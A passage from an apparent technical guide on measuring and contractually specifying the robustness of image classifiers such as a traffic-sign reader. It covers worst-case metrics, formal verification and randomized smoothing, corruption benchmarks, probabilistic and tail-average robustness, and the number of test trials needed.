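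Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that always give the same answer for the same picture. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the original researchers had tried to follow published guidelines for such tests. Networks trained on attacked pictures mostly lost less accuracy, and the best-known one for CIFAR-10 lost only 3 points.

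AutoAttack is still popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it to measure robustness on 1,024 images per network. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test, and other attacks sometimes lower accuracy further. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench therefore lists each defence's best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. A contract that relies on attacks should specify them and the amount of computation, and allow the buyer to try attacks designed for the system.

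### Proofs give a lower bound

A proof covers every alteration in the set, including those that nobody has tried. The share of pictures for which the network is proved to answer correctly under every alteration is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of possible values for each pixel and calculates the range of each later quantity from the ranges before it. The table shows this calculation for the two-neuron network, with two limits on the change per pixel.

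| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $y$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The lowest value of $y$ combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so the answer is "80" for every alteration within the limit. For $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the calculated range of $y$ includes negative values and the method is inconclusive, although the answer is safe up to 0.25. The range is too wide because $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is 0.45 and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is 0.75, and the pixel can't have both values at once.

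Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.6 solves this. In the lower half, $h_1$ is at least 0.7 and $h_2$ at most 0.35, so $y$ is at least 0.05. In the upper half, $h_1$ is at least 0.85 and $h_2$ at most 0.5, so $y$ is again at least 0.05. Both halves are safe, which proves the answer for $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Verification programs combine such splitting, known as branch and bound, with tighter bounds that account for how each neuron depends on the inputs. The number of parts can double with each split, so verification can take a long time.

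Proofs give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Croce and Hein tested a network for recognising handwritten digits that its designers had trained to make proofs easy. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the designers' proofs showed that worst-case accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%. A buyer can therefore accept this network if they require 90% and reject it if they require 95%.

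The range between the proven bounds on worst-case accuracy is often wider. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a CIFAR-10 network that developers had also trained for verification. With changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, a leading program proved the right answer for 66.04% of the 10,000 test pictures and reached no result within 1,000 seconds for another 6.58%. The network's worst-case accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, which doesn't settle whether it meets a requirement of 70%. The unsolved pictures alone took about 180 hours of computing. A contract should state who bears the consequences of an inconclusive result. In a safety clause, this should be the supplier, so that only proven pictures count towards the requirement.

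### Guarantees from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's interior. It replaces the classifier $f$ with a new one, $g$, which runs $f$ on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, and $p$ the probability that $f$ gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. Then $g$'s answer stays the same under any change to the image with a Euclidean length below a radius that depends only on $\sigma$ and $p$.

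Deriving this radius for two possible answers takes three steps:

1. An alteration of length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The majority answer survives if $f$ still gives it on more than half of the moved cloud.
2. We don't know where $f$ gives which answer, so we assume the worst arrangement that is compatible with $p$. According to a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration, with the majority answer on the near side. Since a share $p$ of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the picture, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.
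3. After the alteration, the distance to the boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) - r$, and the share of the cloud on the near side is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. This is more than half as long as

$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With $p = 0.99$, it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. In a greyscale picture with values from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black is an alteration of length 1, so only the larger radius covers it. Turning two white pixels black is an alteration of length 1.41, which neither radius covers.

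*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a general formula for more than two answers, in which $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most frequent answer and the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the two-answer radius is always safe, though it may be smaller than necessary. The paper also proves that the general formula can't be improved if these probabilities are all one knows about $f$.

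Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence limit in the formula. This makes the guarantee statistical. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in a thousand such guarantees may be false. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the lower limit on $p$ is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.55. Even if all copies agree, the radius depends on how many there are:

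| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p (99.9% confidence) | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each further step in the radius takes ten times as much computing. The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the original classifier, so the finished product must also take the vote. A sign reader that processes 30 pictures a second with 1,000 noisy copies each would have to run its network 30,000 times a second. The network must also work on noisy pictures. According to *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), this used to require training the model from scratch, and the practical alternative is to remove noise from the copies before classifying them.

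The method works for networks of any size, but with ordinary Gaussian noise it covers only Euclidean balls, which represent fog and mud poorly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both extensions to other shapes and negative results about the approach. The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the ball, not that it is correct. Testers can turn this guarantee into a lower bound on worst-case accuracy only if they have labels and the true answer is the same throughout the ball.

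### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verification programs that analyse the network itself compete every year on the same tasks. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. Eleven teams submitted programs in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight a year earlier. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of these tasks were easy, since a deliberately simple program that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting settled 1,551. The table shows the winner's results on five groups of tasks.

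| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Residual network for small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

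VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, but its size overstates what is possible because some of its 18 tasks allow a change to only one pixel. The transformers are a fairer test of modern designs. They have only two or three layers and the permitted change is 1/255 per colour value, yet 77 of the 200 tasks remained unsolved.

The road-sign result is the most relevant to a carmaker. The task designers took three pictures of German signs for each of three networks and set five limits on the change per pixel. No program proved a network robust in any of the 45 resulting tasks, and the winning program found counterexamples for 36. One of the networks classifies 96.45% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Nine pictures are a small sample, and these networks are unusual because most of their parameters can only be +1 or −1.

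Programs can also verify how a system behaves under physical changes. In another group of tasks, the camera moves or turns in a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 tasks, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and vibration in a moving car would exceed them.

Verification programs contain errors too. Ladner and colleagues marked one of the winner's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 94 and 58 from two other established programs. They marked none from the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. The designers of these tasks had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so the tasks can't be used to detect false proofs. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Many verifiers also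 assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks run on rounded numbers, so a property proved by a very small margin may not hold for the deployed network. The organisers eventually want every program to output a proof that others can check.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of the international standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. Its three steps are to define the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviour, define the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

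Proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs requires expressing this as a stability property. The property can be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). The closed form corresponds to worst-case accuracy at a given limit, and the open form to the smallest alteration that changes an answer. The stability criterion must state at least the input range, the output range and the expected property, and it must hold throughout the input range, not only for a set of examples. Developers may use it to compare two networks only if both perform the same task and the criterion has the same input range and objective for both.

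These rules would exclude many loose claims of robustness, such as a supplier's report of "92% verified robustness" that doesn't specify the set of alterations. The carmaker still has to choose that set. ISO/IEC also distinguish local properties, which concern alterations of one sample picture, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. A proof about a picture of one 80 sign does not cover a picture of another. Global properties are easier to write when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where the competition's networks receive five numbers that describe the situation in the air. For a sign reader, writing a global property would require defining which pixel patterns show an 80.

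According to the standard, formal methods can have problems of scale but are applicable to all types of neural networks. The competition results suggest that they are applicable to all types only in a loose sense.

### Whether the worst case will ever happen

Critics of worst-case metrics object that the failures in a distance ball may never occur in practice. A common reply is that they will eventually occur if the system is used for long enough. If 100,000 cars each read 20 signs a day through a dirty lens, they make 2 million readings a day, so a dirt pattern with a one-in-a-million chance per reading appears about twice a day.

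A fleet of systems can encounter rare patterns by chance, but a worst case can be far rarer. Suppose a system scores a 1,024-pixel picture by adding up the brightness of its pixels, with a weight of $+w$ for half of them and $-w$ for the other half. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can match the direction of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight and shift the score by $102.4w$. If the directions are random instead, the standard deviation of the shift is only $3.2w$. The attacker's shift is therefore 32 standard deviations from the average, and no fleet will ever encounter it by chance. A failure that needs a shift of 5 standard deviations has a probability of roughly one in 3.5 million, so the fleet would encounter it about every other day.

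But some natural degradation, such as fog or glare, brightens many pixels together. If all the weights in the example were positive, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 would produce the attacker's full shift of $102.4w$. So testers can't dismiss a failure just because they found it with an attack. They have to ask whether something in the domain of use could produce the same alteration, and how often.

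If an attacker could alter the inputs, the specification needs a worst-case requirement, however rare the alteration is in nature. A proof that the system meets this requirement helps only if it covers the alterations the attacker can actually make. For example, a proof for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value does not cover a sticker on the lens.

For natural degradation, a limit on the failure probability is usually enough. A worst-case clause is reasonable if the set of possible degradations is small and every part of it will occur, such as all camera tilts of up to 2 degrees. It is also an option if nobody has measured how often each degradation occurs, because worst-case accuracy requires only the set.

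## Average-case metrics and those between average and worst

If a requirement limits how often a system fails, the simplest metric is average degraded accuracy, the share of correct outputs over inputs and degradations drawn from the degradation model:

$$A_{\text{deg}} = \Pr[f(x') = f^*(x)].$$

Here both the clean picture $x$ and the alteration that turns it into $x'$ are random. For the sign reader, the clean accuracy, $A_{\text{clean}}$, is 80% and $A_{\text{deg}}$ is 70%. The drop, $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{deg}}$, is 10 percentage points, and the ratio $A_{\text{deg}}/A_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.875. *RobustFormer* (2024), a paper on noisy images and videos, calls one minus the drop "absolute robustness" (here 0.90) and the ratio "relative robustness".

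Drop and ratio can rank two systems in opposite orders, as these two invented readers show:

| | Clean accuracy | Average degraded accuracy | Drop | Ratio | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.80 | 2.8-fold |
| Reader 2 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | 1.4-fold |

Reader 2 has the smaller drop, but reader 1 has the better ratio. A driver would want reader 1 because it is right far more often, with or without dirt. A limit on the drop or the ratio works only together with a minimum for clean accuracy, so it is often simpler to set a minimum for average degraded accuracy.

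For very accurate systems, the drop in accuracy and the ratio of degraded to clean accuracy both make a loss look small. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the drop is one point and the ratio is 0.99, but the number of errors has doubled. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) therefore divides the increase in error rate by the clean error rate when it tests noise too faint to see, and treats the result as a minimum requirement.

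Guessing complicates the ratio further. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, with and without the picture. It divides each drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy without the picture. On a set of professional-level questions, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B had a clean accuracy of 31.5% and a visual gain of only 7.1 points. In its worst test condition it lost 7.4 points. Another model, InternVL3.5-14B, lost 9.6 points from 42.0%. Both lost about 23% of their clean accuracy. But Qwen3-VL-4B lost 104% of its visual gain, so it would have done slightly better without the picture, while InternVL3.5-14B lost 64%.

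### Corruption error and flip rate

The best-known average score for image classifiers is the mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced with a test set called ImageNet-C. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 simulated corruptions at five severities each. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

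$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet itself scores 100%, and lower is better. A second version subtracts the clean error first, so it measures how much the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

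The two versions can give opposite impressions of the same network. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean pictures and, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), 60.7% of JPEG-compressed ones. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean error of 23.9% and a corruption error of 77% for compression, so it misclassifies about 46.7% of the compressed pictures. Compression adds about 23 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate but only 17 to AlexNet's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of about 133%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern overall. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but they found no sign in the relative version that robustness itself had improved. The newer networks' gains on corrupted pictures came mainly from better accuracy on pictures in general.

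Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do" for the division. Any baseline gives a valid score, but the choice affects which network scores best. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on pictures with changed brightness and 92.3% on pictures with impulse noise (random pixels of the wrong colour). One point of error on brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, and 3.8 times as much in the relative version. Suppose network A misclassifies 30% of the brightness pictures and 80% of the noisy ones, while network B misclassifies 40% and 68%. B has the lower average error, 54% against 55%, but after division by AlexNet's errors A has the better score, 70% against 72%. These weights come only from the errors of one network from 2012, and nothing about roads or drivers justifies them.

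Some researchers have since replaced AlexNet as the baseline, though others still use it, as in *RECAP* (2026). *PDE+* (2023) divides by the errors of ResNet-18. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) uses AlexNet for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for a smaller version of it, and omits the score for the CIFAR collections because nobody has recommended a baseline for them. The paper on random Lp-norm corruptions assumes a baseline that is always wrong, which turns the score into the plain average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the AlexNet version, and warns that researchers have also prepared the test pictures in slightly different ways. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a "mean corruption error of 80%".

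Drenkow and colleagues object that plain averages give every corruption the same weight, however rare or harmless it is. A contract can instead list the error rate for each degradation and weight each rate by that degradation's measured frequency in the domain of use.

A benchmark and a contract also need different rules about training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how networks perform on corruptions absent from their training data, so they told researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C images. Drenkow and colleagues found corruptions in the training data of 18 of the 53 studies they reviewed, and in ten of those the corruptions seemed to match the ones in the test. Such a match spoils a benchmark, but a carmaker wants its supplier to train on images taken through dirty lenses, and only has to keep the test's particular dirt patterns secret.

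For stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second test set, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by tilting. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes:

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)}) \ne f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right].$$

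Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the first, clean one. By that comparison, the sign reader's flip probability is 16%, since its prediction preservation is 84%.

For a video, a metric can compare each frame's answer with the previous frame's or with the first frame's, and the results can differ. If a sign reader answers 80, 80, 60, 60, 60 on five frames, its answer changes at one of the four steps, but three of the four later answers differ from the first. If it answers 80, 60, 80, 60, 80, its answer changes at all four steps, but only two later answers differ from the first. Comparing with the previous frame suits a limit on how often the display flickers, and comparing with the first frame suits a limit on how long a changed number stays on the display.

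### Effective robustness

Since accurate networks tend to do well on degraded pictures too, a good average may say little about robustness. Effective robustness is the gain beyond what clean accuracy predicts. As Drenkow and colleagues describe it, researchers fit a curve $\beta$ to the results of many existing models, so that $\beta(A_{\text{clean}})$ is the accuracy one would expect on the changed pictures. The effective robustness of a model is then

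$$A_{\text{deg}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}}).$$

Researchers devised effective robustness for natural shifts between datasets, but it works the same way for dirt. Suppose sign readers with 80% accuracy on clean pictures typically reach 66% on dirty ones, and those with 90% typically reach 78%. The reader in the running example has a clean accuracy of 80% and gets 70% on dirty pictures, so its effective robustness is +4 points. After its supplier retrains it, it gets 90% on clean pictures and 76% on dirty ones. Its effective robustness falls to −2 points, although drivers with dirty lenses now see the right number more often.

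The supplier's engineers can learn from this that the new training method improved general accuracy but gave no extra protection against dirt. But the buyer should not put effective robustness into the contract. The curve changes whenever somebody adds models to the collection, so a product could fall below the limit without changing.

### What an average hides in current models

*VLM-RobustBench* has 133 test conditions, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven changes without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down. Saxena and colleagues applied them to 869 questions that depend heavily on the picture, and compared nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows four of these models, with average drops calculated from the published visual gains and relative errors.

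| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Drop in the worst condition | Conditions with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 32.1 points | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points | 9.8% |

A severe failure here is a loss of more than a tenth of the clean accuracy. Each of the four models loses around 30 points in at least one condition, although all four look very robust by average drop. Molmo2-8B has the second-smallest average drop in the table but the largest worst-condition drop of all nine models.

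The worst condition for a model is often not the one that looks worst to a person. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for strong darkening. The largest drops came from enlarging the picture, elastic distortion and zoom blur.

However, the relevance of the worst condition depends on which conditions are on the list. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity, but a camera bolted to a car won't produce upside-down pictures. The drop in the worst condition also corresponds to accuracy when the single worst pattern is applied to all pictures, not to worst-case accuracy.

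Such failures would show up under the draft ISO/IEC standard, which requires testers to compare robustness in each part of the domain of use with the threshold for that part and, whenever possible, to measure the drop for each perturbation separately.

### Counting the inputs that pass

An average counts failures the same way whether they are spread over all inputs or concentrated on a few. Suppose one sign reader always reads seven signs out of ten and never reads the other three, while another reads every sign under seven dirt patterns out of ten. Both have an average degraded accuracy of 70%, but drivers who rely on the first will never get a correct reading of those three signs.

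Probabilistic robustness separates the two. For each picture, it uses the failure probability, the chance that a randomly drawn degradation makes the system fail. The picture passes if this chance is at most some limit $\rho$, and the score is the share of pictures that pass:

$$Q(\rho) = \Pr_x\left[\,\Pr_{x'}[f(x') \ne f^*(x)] \le \rho\,\right].$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition to relax the requirement that a system withstand every alteration. At $\rho = 0.1$, the reader that always fails on three signs scores 70% and the other scores 0%.

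In the running example, the failure probabilities are 0 for A and B, 0.1 for C, 0.4 for D and 1 for E. With $\rho$ below 0.1, only A and B pass, and the score of 40% equals worst-case accuracy. At $\rho = 0.1$, C also passes and the score is 60%. At $\rho = 0.4$, D passes and the score rises to 80%, above the average degraded accuracy of 70%. This can happen because a picture that passes counts in full, even if the reader fails on four of its ten copies. A score therefore needs to be reported with its $\rho$, because a supplier who can choose $\rho$ freely can make almost any reader look good.

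The score does limit the average from both sides. Pictures that pass have an accuracy of at least $1-\rho$, and pictures that do not pass have an error of more than $\rho$, so

$$(1-\rho)\,Q(\rho) \;\le\; A_{\text{deg}} \;\le\; 1 - \rho\,(1 - Q(\rho)).$$

For $\rho = 0.1$ and a score of 60%, the average degraded accuracy lies between 54% and 96%. The range is wide because $Q$ does not measure how badly the other pictures fail. Strict limits make the range useful. For example, if 96% of pictures pass at $\rho = 0.01$, the average is at least 95%.

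When errors have a size, Robey and colleagues replace the pass mark with the smallest value that the deviation exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. This measure is known in finance as value at risk. For picture D, which the reader misreads by 20 km/h on four copies, it is 20 km/h at $\rho = 0.1$ and zero at $\rho = 0.4$. The latter would still be zero if the reader were 60 km/h off on those four copies, because the measure doesn't depend on the size of the errors it leaves out.

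### Averaging over the worst cases

A tail average takes those errors into account. For each picture, it is the mean deviation over the worst share $\alpha$ of the degradations. In the running example, the worst fifth of each picture's ten copies is two copies. The reader gets both right for A and B, one of two for C, and none for D and E, so the average accuracy over the worst fifth is

$$\frac{100\% + 100\% + 50\% + 0\% + 0\%}{5} = 50\%.$$

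Tail accuracy is 40% over the worst tenth of copies, the same as worst-case accuracy. It is 60% over the worst half and 70% over all copies. Unlike probabilistic robustness, tail accuracy can never exceed the average. When deviation is measured in km/h, the mean error over the worst fifth is 10 km/h, between the overall average of 5.4 km/h and the worst-case average of 12 km/h.

Finance has long used the tail average under the name conditional value at risk. One can compute it without sorting the degradations, as the minimum over a threshold $t$:

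$$T_\alpha(x) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, \ell - t)\right] \right\}.$$

For picture C, with a loss $\ell$ of 1 for a wrong answer and $\alpha = 0.2$, the best threshold is $t = 0$, which gives a tail average of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For D, $t = 0$ would give 0.4/0.2 = 2, so $t = 1$ is better and gives 1. Because calculating the tail average is a simple minimisation, developers can also train a network to reduce it. Robey and colleagues train their network this way because the tail average is never smaller than the value at risk for the same share.

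In 2021, Rice and colleagues proposed another way to move between the average and the worst case, which is to raise each loss to a power $q$, average the results, and take the $q$-th root. At $q = 1$ this is the average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. In the running example, one minus this figure is 70% for $q = 1$, 61% for $q = 2$, 46% for $q = 10$, and 40% in the limit. Robey and colleagues object that the method takes a lot of computation and that $q$ has no clear relation to robustness. The second objection is more serious for a specification, because people can discuss whether a reader may fail under 1% of dirt patterns but would struggle to discuss whether $q$ should be 2 or 10.

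### What training experiments found

Robey and colleagues compared their method with nine others on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. An alteration could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and all such alterations were equally likely. They drew 100 random alterations of each picture for the average and probabilistic scores, and used a gradient attack for the worst case.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average under random noise | Accuracy under attack | Share passing at ρ = 0.01 |
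|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| On attacked pictures | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Rice and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Tail average | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The paper's text reports a lead of more than six points at $\rho = 0.01$, but its table shows a lead of 5.65 points over the best rival, a variant of training on attacked pictures. The lead was smaller for house numbers (1.8 points) and handwritten digits (0.2 points).

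The 0.7% figure means that an attacker can fool the network on nearly all of the pictures, even though it withstands 99% of random alterations on 88.6% of them. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that add up, so a good probabilistic robustness score is no evidence that a network can resist attacks, even at a small $\rho$.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on a larger scale, using 229 trained networks, ten architectures and seven image datasets. They conclude that training on attacked images usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods.

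This conclusion depends on which pictures are counted. Zhang and colleagues compute probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the network classifies correctly when clean. In the running example, this would remove picture E and raise the score at $\rho = 0.1$ from 60% to 75%. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives a figure for all pictures, except that it misses the few that the network classifies correctly only when noise is added. The last two columns of the table apply this multiplication to their CIFAR-10 results with the network ResNet-18.

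| Training method | Clean accuracy | Passing at ρ = 0.01, correct pictures only | Passing at ρ = 0.01, all pictures | Average accuracy under noise four times as strong, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| Tail average | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61.4% |
| On attacked pictures | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 79.5% |

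When all pictures are counted, training on random noise scores best at $\rho = 0.01$ and training on attacked pictures scores worst, because the resulting network gets more clean pictures wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave out pictures that the network gets wrong when clean, arguing that a network that keeps a wrong answer is not robust in any meaningful sense. That is true, but the definition by Robey and colleagues compares answers with the correct label, so these pictures already count as failures, and leaving them out hides errors that the user will experience.

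The last column supports Zhang and colleagues' case better. Under noise about four times as strong as in training, the network trained on attacked pictures is clearly ahead even when all pictures are counted. A developer who can't say how strong the noise will be has a good reason to consider this kind of training.

### How many trials a limit needs

Testers estimate all these figures from samples, and small failure rates need large ones. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failure can be 95% confident that $p$ is below the value at which this chance is 5%:

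$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the failure rate is below 0.001, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. For 0.00001, they need about 300,000.

The size of the test also matters to the supplier. A reader with a true failure rate of 0.0001, ten times better than a limit of 0.001, still has at least one failure in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time. If the contract instead allows one failure in about 4,740 trials, the buyer has the same 95% confidence and this reader passes 92% of the time. Both sides have to agree on the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, because a supplier who is allowed to keep testing until the results look good will eventually pass.

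Trials must also be independent, which rules out testing many dirty copies of the same sign. Suppose a reader always misreads the same 1% of signs and reads the rest correctly. A tester takes 30 signs and makes 100 dirty copies of each. There is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that the 30 include none of the misread signs. In that case all 3,000 trials succeed, and the formula gives a limit of 0.1% when the true failure rate is 1%. To bound the average failure rate, testers should therefore draw a new sign and a new dirt pattern for each trial.

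Probabilistic robustness also needs many altered copies of each picture. With 100 alterations per picture, as in both studies above, a picture passes at $\rho = 0.01$ if at most one of them causes a failure. A picture with a true failure probability of 0.02, twice the limit, passes in 40% of tests, and one exactly at the limit fails in 26%. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of pictures, so the test is good enough to compare training methods. A claim about a single picture would need about 300 alterations without a failure, or about 3,000 for $\rho = 0.001$.

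### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Three hundred thousand trials are feasible in a simulator but not on a slow system, and they are too few to estimate much smaller failure rates. Zhang and colleagues cite 2019 work by Webb and colleagues as an early way to estimate such small rates. Multilevel splitting, a general method, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of steps that are each fairly likely. It needs a number that measures how close the system is to failing, such as the margin by which the right answer leads. The system fails when this margin falls below zero.

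1. Draw, say, 1,000 random degradations and compute the margin for each.
2. Set a level so that the tenth with the smallest margins lies below it, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy in small random steps, and reject any step that takes the margin back above the level. The rule for accepting steps must also keep the degradations as probable as they are in the original distribution, so that the copies end up like fresh draws from below the level.
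4. Set a new, lower level in the same way, and repeat until at least a tenth of the copies are failures.
5. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

One example is the system from the section on worst-case metrics, which adds up the brightness of 1,024 pixels. It fails if random changes shift its score by more than 5 standard deviations. Without sampling error, the rounds would go as follows.

| Round | Shift exceeded (standard deviations) | Share of the current sample | Probability so far |
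|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 7 | 5 (failure) | 0.29 | 0.00000029 |

The result agrees with the earlier figure of one in 3.5 million. With ten small steps per copy in each round after the first, the method takes about 61,000 runs of the system. Simple sampling would need about 35 million runs to see ten failures.

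The method can also miss failures. For example, a growing mud splash may lower a sign reader's margin gradually, while a certain thin scratch makes it fail suddenly, even though similar scratches barely affect the margin. The levels then direct the search towards the mud, and the estimate leaves out the scratch. Repeating the procedure with new random draws shows how much the estimate varies, but every repetition may miss the same scratch. The 3/n rule avoids this problem because it relies only on counting failures. Splitting also needs a simulator that can change a degradation in small steps, so it does not work with a fixed set of photographs taken through dirty lenses.

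### When the test draws from the wrong distribution

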